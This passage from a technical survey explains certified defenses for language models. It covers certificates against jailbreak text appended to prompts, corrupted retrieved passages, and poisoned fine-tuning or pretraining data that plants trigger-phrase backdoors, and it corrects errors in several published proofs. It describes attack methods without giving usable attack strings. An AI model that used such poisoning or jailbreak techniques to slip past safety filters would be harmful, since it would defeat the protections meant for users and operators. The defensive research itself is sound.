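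Many requests now combine text with an image, and separate certificates for the two do not guarantee that the prediction is stable when both change. Suppose we make noisy copies of a request by a method that hides a changed word with probability 0.9 and adds Gaussian noise to the image, and the model labels 75% of the copies "unsafe". Changing one word can lower that share to 65%, and moving the image by half the standard deviation of its noise can lower it to 57%. Either change alone leaves a majority, but together they can lower the share to 48%.

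Delattre and colleagues extended the knapsack argument to text-image pairs in 2026. Because the noise on the text and the noise on the image are independent, the ratio for a pair is the text's ratio times the image's. The worst filter adds pairs in order of this product until the knapsack is full. The Gaussian noise simplifies the calculation because it makes the product vary continuously, so a single cut-off fills the knapsack exactly and no item needs splitting.

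They tested the method on LLaVA-Guard, a safety filter for text with images. From a collection of hateful memes, they selected 400 pairs in which the text and the image each look safe alone but not together. Averaged over the 100 pairs for which at least one of the methods could certify something, the joint certificate covered 3.07 appended tokens, compared with 3.26 for text alone. When changes could fall anywhere in the text, the joint certificate covered 0.33 tokens, compared with 1.02 for text alone.

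The image radius was 3.76 with one appended token and 3.99 for the image alone. Both figures depend on the same tiny threshold, so they can't be compared directly with the smaller image radii in earlier sections. With that threshold, an image that gets 50% of the vote has a radius of 3.91σ, whereas a majority rule would give it none. Each certificate took about 500 seconds on a fast graphics card.

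### When the output is a whole reply

A chatbot produces sentences rather than labels from a fixed list. If every different reply counted as its own class, replies to noisy copies of an input would rarely match. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, solve this by adding a judge, usually another language model, which can label each reply harmful or harmless, match it to one of a robot's possible actions, or group replies that mean the same. The model and the judge together form a classifier, so the theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies. They add noise only to the image, so the guarantee covers l2 changes to the image while the text stays fixed. Chen and colleagues describe a similar construction for noise in the text, but warn that it may not give a useful bound.

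The judge makes mistakes. Suppose it mislabels a share ε of the harmless replies and the same share of the harmful ones. If it calls a share q of the replies harmless, the true share is

p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

With q = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, p is 0.94. The judge's random mistakes make q closer to one half than p is, so using q in place of p only makes the radius smaller. Seferis and colleagues conclude that an operator who knows only that ε is below one half can safely ignore the judge's errors.

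That conclusion requires the errors to be equally common in both directions. Suppose a judge never flags a harmless reply but misses 40% of the harmful ones. If only 30% of the replies are harmless, the judge labels 58% of all replies harmless, and the procedure certifies a harmless majority when most replies are harmful. The judge's majority verdict is still guaranteed not to change, but it shows that most replies are harmless only if someone has measured how often the judge misses harmful ones.

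Generating a reply takes far longer than classifying an image, so 100,000 noisy copies are out of the question. Seferis and colleagues argue that two to three orders of magnitude fewer are enough. The lower bound on p is approximately

p − z · √(p(1 − p)/n),

where n is the number of copies and z is about 3.3 for α = 0.001. In the earlier example with σ = 0.5 and a 90% vote, going from 100,000 copies to 1,000 reduced the radius only from 0.63 to 0.56. With 100 copies it is still about 0.42, although the ceiling for near-unanimous votes is then much lower.

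### Erasing tokens and checking again

Kumar and co-authors (2023) proposed erase-and-check, which gives a much simpler guarantee for text added to a harmful request and needs no noise. It runs a safety filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions. If someone appends up to d tokens to a harmful request, one version is the original request, so erase-and-check blocks the longer prompt whenever the filter would have flagged the original. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) reports that Kumar and co-authors achieved certified detection rates of 92% and 99% with the two filters they tried.

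The guarantee covers only harmful prompts. A harmless prompt is blocked if the filter wrongly flags any of its d + 1 versions, so a filter that wrongly flags 1% of texts could block up to 21% of harmless prompts when d = 20. The number of versions also grows quickly if the added tokens can appear anywhere in the prompt. Covering up to three added tokens in a 50-token prompt then means checking 20,876 versions, compared with four if the added tokens must come last.

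### Assuming that attacks are fragile

SmoothLLM (Robey et al., 2023) randomly changes some characters in each of N copies of the prompt, runs the model on each copy, and follows the majority verdict of a judge on the answers. Its certificate relies on an assumption about the attacker's added text rather than a limit on its length: the text must be k-unstable, meaning that it has no effect once any k of its characters have changed. The proof then only requires calculating how often the random changes hit at least k of those characters.

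Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. As more characters changed, the success rate of known attacks fell exponentially but did not reach zero. For one combination of model and attack, the fitted curve levels off at 1.3%. They therefore use a weaker assumption, that at most a share ε of the altered copies still succeed once at least k characters have changed.

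In their example, an attacker added 100 of a prompt's 240 characters, and SmoothLLM changes 24 of the 240 at random in each copy. In 98% of the copies, at least k = 6 of the attacker's characters change. With ε = 0.05, each copy is then safe with probability at least 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.93, and a vote among ten copies almost never fails.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra fit ε to success rates averaged over many attacks, but the voting guarantee holds only if ε is valid for each attack. An average of 5% could mean that 5% of the added texts survive nearly every random change. Voting would not help against those texts, so the defence would fail on 5% of attacks however many copies it used. The bound therefore describes attacks like those in the sample and is not a certificate, which would have to cover the worst possible attack.

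### Training a model to read masked prompts

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) returns to masking, which needs no assumption about the attacker's text. The system keeps the operator's instructions visible and hides a random part of the user's message. A vote over the model's responses then decides whether to refuse. Chat models handle such fragments poorly, so Cheng and colleagues fine-tune Llama-3 to respond correctly to masked prompts. Against one family of known attacks, the success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. The system kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests, compared with 74.3% for a defense using random character changes.

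The condition that Cheng and colleagues print for their certificate is too weak. The masking proof requires a lead of more than 2Δ, which is 2 − 2P₀, where P₀ is the chance that a mask hides every changed token. The printed condition requires a lead of only 1 − 2P₀. In the 20-word sentence with 4 words kept, it would certify a vote of 51 to 49 against three changed words, although a single changed word could reverse that vote. The paper also calls the certificate deterministic, but the method estimates the vote from random samples, so the certificate has a small chance of error. The stricter condition would make the method sound but reduce its radii.

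### Answering from each passage separately

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which they search a collection of documents and give the model the passages they find. The untrusted text is often in these passages rather than in the user's message. If the model reads ten passages in one prompt, a single corrupted passage can influence the whole answer. The certificates above are of little use here because the attacker may control every word in that passage.

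RobustRAG, a 2024 method by Xiang and co-authors, applies the idea behind shard voting to passages. The model answers the question once per passage, seeing only that passage, and the system combines the answers. A corrupted passage can then change only the answer based on it, whatever it contains. Suppose seven of ten passages lead to one answer, two to another and one to none. Replacing a good passage with a corrupted one reduces the lead of five by at most two, so two replacements cannot change the winning answer, but three might.

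Free-form answers rarely match word for word, so RobustRAG extracts keywords from each one. It keeps the keywords that occur in enough answers to meet a threshold and asks the model to write a final answer from them. A few corrupted passages can't remove a keyword that most answers share, or add one that appears only in the answers based on those passages. They can change whether keywords close to the threshold are kept, so the certification procedure checks the sets of keywords that could result and takes the worst final answer. Another version combines the model's next-token probabilities at each step.

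The guarantee fails if an attacker controls most of the retrieved passages. Answering from the passages separately also makes the system worse at questions that require facts from several of them, because no single run of the model includes all those facts.

### Edits and meaning

The number of edits is a poor measure of how much a text's meaning has changed. Inserting "not" into a review is one edit, but it should usually change a good classifier's answer. Paraphrasing a 20-word request may take 15 edits and leave its meaning intact. AdaptDel+'s largest average radius was 12.35 words, for emails of about 228 words. For the safety filter based on GPT-4o, the average radius was about two tokens when changes could fall anywhere in the request. Huang and colleagues call edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

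A guarantee about a few edited tokens does not cover a request reworded throughout. Erase-and-check and SmoothLLM don't cover it either, because both assume that the harmful request appears in plain form with something added to it. When the harmful purpose is spread across the whole wording, there is no added part to erase or disrupt. Pratap and colleagues tested such requests on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and found that erasing more tokens did not change how many succeeded.

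One partial remedy is to limit which words may replace each other instead of how many may change. In 2020, Ye and co-authors certified text classifiers against replacing any number of words with synonyms from a fixed list. These substitutions are closer to paraphrasing, but they don't include reordering a sentence or putting a request in a different setting. Certifying stability under all changes that preserve meaning would require an exact definition of which texts mean the same. For open-ended requests, the only practical test of this so far is another model's judgement, which an attacker may also be able to mislead.

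## What can be certified about a language model's training data?

The certificates in the previous section cover changes to the prompt for a fixed model. Poisoning and deletion requests require certificates that cover changes to the training data for a fixed prompt. In February 2026, Ghitu and Wicker adapted shard voting to generated text. They split a fine-tuning dataset into shards, train one copy of a pretrained language model on each, and let the copies vote on the output. As with images, inserting or removing one training example can change at most one copy's vote.

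### A changed token changes everything after it

A language model writes one token at a time, and each choice depends on the tokens before it. Suppose 20 models vote on the first token of a reply, and the three candidates get 12, 7 and 1 votes. For the second token, the split is 18, 1 and 1. By the usual rule, the first choice withstands two changes to the training data and the second withstands eight. But five changes could replace the first token. The certificate for eight changes would then no longer apply, because the models would be choosing the second token after a different first token, and the original vote didn't cover that case.

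The solution is to certify the text token by token from the start. Two changes can't alter the first token, so the models still receive the same beginning when they predict the second, and two changes can't alter that token either. The limit for the whole text is the smallest limit among its tokens, so a close vote near the beginning weakens the guarantee for everything after it.

Ghitu and Wicker call a text stable if no allowed change to the training data can alter any of its tokens. Stability is often stricter than necessary. Starting a reply about cleaning a kitchen with "To" instead of "You" harms nobody, but a reply that recommends mixing bleach with ammonia could injure someone. Ghitu and Wicker therefore also define validity, which holds if no allowed change can make the system produce a named harmful output.

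### How many votes a harmful token needs

Ghitu and Wicker introduce an algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, to certify validity. It calculates how many votes an attacker would have to move to make a particular token win. Suppose someone asks for dangerous instructions, 20 models vote on the first word of the reply, and the attacker wants "Sure" to win. To move as few votes as possible, the attacker always takes the next vote from whichever word is leading.

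| Votes moved | "I" | "Sorry" | "As" | "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 7 |

"Sure" can't win after three changes, because it needs five to win outright, or four if it wins ties. Stability is weaker here, because moving two votes from "I" to "Sorry" already changes the first word.

The published pseudocode mistakenly returns the target's final number of votes, which is 6 in this example, instead of the number of votes moved, which is 4. As written, it would certify the prediction against five changes, although five are enough for the attack to succeed. Subtracting the target's starting votes corrects the error. The two numbers are the same when the target starts with no votes.

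To rule out a harmful sentence, the algorithm gives the models the text before each token and checks whether that token could win. Ghitu and Wicker report the smallest number of changes that any token needs, which is a sound but very conservative bound. If the words "mix", "bleach", "with" and "ammonia" need 4, 3, 1 and 8 changes, the method reports 1, although an attacker who wants all four words needs at least 8. The guarantee also covers only that exact wording. Ruling out the advice itself would require a list of every way to phrase it.

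### Phrases and conversations

Voting on every token is slow because each model must wait for the others before continuing. In the phrase-level version, each model writes several tokens on its own, and the vote is on the whole phrase. Small differences in wording then split the vote. If nine of 20 models write "I'm sorry, but I can't" and eight write "I'm sorry, I can't", a single change to the data can reverse the result, even though all 17 phrases begin with the same words.

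Checking validity with five-token phrases takes a fifth as many model runs as with single tokens, and Ghitu and Wicker found similar guarantees. Later phrases were often more stable than earlier ones because the models tended to end up with the same stock refusal. In these stability tests, each model wrote its whole answer once, without seeing the results of earlier votes, so the winning phrases may come from different answers and not fit together. The certificate for a later phrase is still sound because each vote depends on only one shard.

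In a conversation, the user may respond to an answer by asking "Are you sure?", so an attacker has to control both replies with the same altered dataset. Ghitu and Wicker adapt the collective certificates of Chen and colleagues to this case, using a solver to find how many prompts one altered dataset can affect. Their formula gives the share of prompts on which the attacker succeeds, so the certified share is one minus that. The formula also misidentifies which shards the attacker cannot alter, although the proof describes them correctly.

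### Choosing a tool

The largest experiment tested an assistant that answers requests by calling one of 150 software tools. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 training examples into 500 shards of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of the billion-parameter model OLMo-2-1B-Instruct on each shard. They counted every other valid tool call as harmful.

| | All layers adapted | Last three layers adapted | No fine-tuning |
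|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tool | 67% | 54% | 40% |
| Median number of changes needed | 249 | 163 | – |
| Time per answer on one GPU | 150 seconds | about 25 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

With 500 models, the median could not have exceeded 250, so a median of 249 means that nearly all the models chose the same tool for a typical request. The 249 changes amount to 0.5% of the training set, or 0.25% if the attacker edits existing examples, because each edit counts as two changes. About a third of the choices were wrong, and the certificates cover those as well.

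The 150 seconds come from running 500 models one after another. With enough graphics cards to run them all at once, an answer would again take about 0.3 seconds, but the total amount of computation would be the same.

An operator can compute the certificate for each request as it arrives, which offers some protection against backdoors. If a request contains a trigger and the answer's certificate covers as many changes to the training data as the attacker made, models trained on the clean data would have given the same answer to the same request, trigger included. The certificate does not guarantee that they would give this answer to the request without the trigger.

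### Preference data

Developers also train chat models on pairs of replies, one of which a person preferred. Ghitu and Wicker split a public dataset of such pairs into 20 shards and trained copies of three models with one to four billion parameters. For validity, the harmful target was the reply in each pair that was more helpful but possibly unsafe. These are the results for Gemma2-2B:

| Changes to the training data | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
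|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token stable, plain vote | 86.3% | 66.2% | 45.2% | 26.8% | 9.6% |
| First token stable, run-off | 100% | 98.9% | 90.6% | 72.5% | 42.4% |
| Average number of stable tokens, plain vote | 5.75 | 2.55 | 1.26 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Average number of stable tokens, run-off | 8.31 | 5.92 | 3.18 | 1.74 | 0.78 |
| First harmful token ruled out | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | 65.6% | 26.2% |
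| First harmful token ruled out, collectively | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 95.5% |

With nine changes, plain voting kept the first token stable for 45.5% of prompts on OLMo-1B and 22.5% on Qwen1.5-4B. Even with one change, no combination of model and method averaged more than about eight stable tokens, which is enough for the start of a refusal but not for a paragraph.

The last row is for batches of 100 prompts. At nine changes, it guarantees that an attacker fails on an average of 95.5 prompts per batch, but it doesn't specify which ones. If an attacker targets only one prompt, the much weaker guarantee in the row above applies.

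Ghitu and Wicker conclude that ordinary fine-tuning on examples is much more secure than training on preferences. Their experiments don't isolate that difference, since one had 500 shards and a choice among 150 tools, while the other had 20 shards and free text.

### What the shared model contributes

All these models start from the same pretrained weights, so the proof covers only the fine-tuning data. The shared weights probably also explain much of the agreement. In the tool experiment, each shard had fewer examples than there were tools. If the tools were equally common, about half of the models would have had no fine-tuning example of the tool that a given request needs. Yet for a typical request, nearly all of them chose the same tool. This agreement must come largely from pretraining and from general patterns that any 100 examples can teach. Fine-tuning still mattered, because adapting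 all the layers gave higher accuracy and more agreement than adapting only three. In the preference experiment, each copy was trained for only 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for a single model trained on all the data.

Relying on a shared model is reasonable if the developer trusts it and wants to guard against bad fine-tuning data. But the large certificates obtained this way are a poor guide to what voting could achieve among models trained from scratch.

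### Votes drawn at random

The proof holds only if an unchanged shard gives an unchanged vote, which Levine and Feizi ensured by fixing the random seeds used in training. Language models usually also add randomness when they generate text. At a temperature of zero, a model picks the most likely token, while at higher temperatures it draws a token at random, with more likely tokens drawn more often. Ghitu and Wicker used a temperature of 0.25 for stability and 0.15 for validity.

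If the models draw new random numbers for every answer, their votes can change even when the training data does not. The operator can prevent this by fixing the random numbers for each model and position in advance. The certificate then covers only the answer produced with those numbers.

In *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) go further and use the same random numbers to sample from every model. If two models each assign 60% to "yes" and 40% to "no", they agree only 52% of the time with separate random numbers but always agree with shared ones. Sharing random numbers reduces disagreement due to chance without making each model's text less varied. They used this method to limit what a system's output reveals about its training data. With 128 sets of added weights on one frozen GPT-2, the models agreed unanimously at most positions. Each record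 was in the training data of half the models, so their votes would give no useful removal radius. With disjoint shards, shared random numbers should produce larger certificates than independent sampling.

### Sharding a pretraining corpus

A useful certificate for pretraining should cover at least 250 inserted documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included poisoned documents. With 250 of these documents, every model learned to write gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 were not enough. The number needed hardly depended on the size of the model or its dataset. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

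Shard voting needs a lead of about 500 votes to cover 250 insertions, so it needs at least 500 models even if they all agree. Souly and colleagues trained their models on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of computing power. Splitting the data for their 13-billion-parameter model into 500 shards would leave 520 million tokens per shard, enough under that rule for a model with 26 million parameters, which is much smaller than GPT-2.

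A larger corpus helps. Google trained its 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on 13 trillion tokens. Splitting these into 500 shards would put 26 billion tokens in each, enough to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Together the 500 models would have 650 billion parameters, so generating one token would take about 24 times as much computation as with the Gemma model. Training them would take relatively little computation, because each model is small and would be trained on only one shard.

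The larger drawback is that the models would be less capable. Each would learn only what a small model can from 0.2% of the corpus, and on ImageNet voting recovered only a little of the accuracy lost by splitting the data. The models would also disagree more because they would lack a shared starting point. If the leading token typically got 75% of the votes and the runner-up 10%, a lead of 500 votes would require about 770 models, each trained on even less data.

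Such a system would probably be much safer against real attacks than its certificate indicates. The proof assumes that one poisoned document can control a model's vote, but Souly and colleagues found that 100 documents could not backdoor even their smallest model. If the same holds for each shard, an attacker would need more than 25,000 documents to control half of 500 models. However, nobody has proved that controlling a model takes more than 100 documents, and a different attack might need fewer.

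### Training one model privately

Differentially private training avoids the split by clipping the gradient from each piece of text and adding noise, which limits how much that piece can influence a single model. The *VaultGemma* (2025) report describes a one-billion-parameter model that Google pretrained entirely this way, on the 13-trillion-token dataset used for Gemma 2 27B. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

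The model answered 11.2% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B, a similar model trained without privacy protection, and 6.0% for the largest GPT-2. The VaultGemma team considers it as useful overall as non-private models from about five years earlier. In a test with about a million training samples, they found no sign that the model had memorised any of them.

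We can convert this guarantee into a removal radius. According to *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022), changing k records multiplies ε by k and δ by

(e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1).

Suppose there are two possible answers, and a fresh run of private training gives the less likely one with probability q. It remains the less likely answer after k sequences change if e^(kε)q plus the enlarged δ is below one half. At ε = 2, the leading answer must have a probability above 93.2% to be certified against one changed sequence, 99.1% against two and 99.9% against three. At 13 sequences the enlarged δ exceeds 1, so the formula can't certify more than 12 changes, even for an answer that every training run would give.

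These radii are also hard to use, because estimating q takes many training runs and Google released only one model, which it trained on 2,048 specialised chips. The two-number summary of privacy is probably also loose, as it was for images.

### Which unit does the guarantee protect?

VaultGemma's guarantee applies to a single sequence, but a deletion request usually concerns a whole document or a person. The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' study averaged 1,680 tokens, and a document of that length would span at least two sequences. The VaultGemma dataset could also include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate. Removing one such document could therefore affect 14 sequences, which is more than the formula can certify.

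Deleting a document also differs from the change the privacy proof considers, which is blanking out one sequence and leaving the others in place. If a developer deletes a document and packs the remaining text into sequences again, the text in many later sequences may shift. A guarantee for deletion would need a fixed way of dividing each document's text that doesn't depend on which other documents are present.

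With whole documents as the unit, a leading answer with a probability of 99% would withstand 250 changes only if ε were at most about 0.016, which is less than a hundredth of VaultGemma's ε of 2. Guarding the same answer against one deletion at a time requires much less privacy, and an ε of 3.9 per document would be enough.

### Private fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a public model privately takes far less computing power, but the guarantee again leaves out the pretraining data. The loss of accuracy can also be large. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) gives these results for LLaMA-3.2-1B:

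| Training | News topics | Whether one sentence follows from another |
|---|---|---|
| Without privacy | 90.1% | 79.5% |
| ε = 8 | 77.1% | 48.3% |
| ε = 5 | 76.0% | 47.2% |
| ε = 3 | 75.3% | 46.2% |

Even the weakest of these guarantees lowers performance by 13 points on the first task and 31 on the second. At ε = 8, an answer would need a probability above 99.98% to withstand a single change.

Some methods reduce the performance lost to private training. Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, let a second program adjust the clipping and noise during training, and report an average gain of 5.6% on downstream tasks for models up to Mistral-7B. *DP-SelFT* (2026) selects which layers receive the noisy updates. Gains of this size still leave ε far above 0.016.

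Privately trained models have particular trouble learning new facts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia articles written after its original training. They then asked it to write articles about AI products it had not seen before and checked the claims. Without privacy, 37.7% of the claims were correct, compared with 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The original model scored 32.9%, so the ε = 8 result showed no sign that the fine-tuned model had learned anything about these products. The privately trained models made false claims about what they had failed to learn instead of leaving it out.

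Some of this loss is unavoidable in any method with a large removal radius. If only three documents mention a fact, removing all three leaves nothing to learn it from. A system can have a removal radius of three or more for the correct answer only if it would give that answer without those documents. A large removal radius is therefore possible for common knowledge and widely shared habits, such as refusing dangerous requests, but not for facts that a model learns from one or two pages.

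A privacy guarantee also doesn't control what a model writes. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani made some of their models memorise a test string. The system still produced the string about as often as before at a setting where an observer could not tell whether it was in the private data.

### Feedback that arrives over time

The voting certificates assume that someone collects a dataset and then trains on it. Developers may instead keep updating a model with feedback from its users, and an attacker can watch the model change and choose each new piece of feedback accordingly. Shard voting has a further problem. If one false rating changes the model's replies, honest users see different replies and give different ratings, so a single attacker can indirectly change many more training examples than they contributed.

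*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee against an attacker who adapts in this way. At each step, the attacker supplies the new data point with a fixed probability, such as 5%, and may choose it after seeing the model's current parameters. The goal is to limit the model's average loss over a long time.

The proof assigns a number λ(θ) to every setting θ of the parameters. Suppose that, from any setting and for any choice the attacker makes, the current loss plus the expected increase in λ is at most c. Over many steps, the increases in λ add up to its last value minus its first. If λ is bounded, this difference becomes negligible when divided by the number of steps, so the average loss is at most c. Any such function λ gives a valid bound, and a solver searches for one that makes c small.

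Bose and colleagues worked out this guarantee for estimating an average and for linear classifiers. They also applied it to helpfulness ratings of chatbot replies, using a linear model on features from a fixed BERT model. The guarantee covers this simple model of people's preferences but not a language model trained with it. It also assumes that honest feedback always comes from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover cases where changes to the chatbot lead honest users to give different ratings. It limits only the average loss, so it can't guarantee that any particular rating or reply stays the same.
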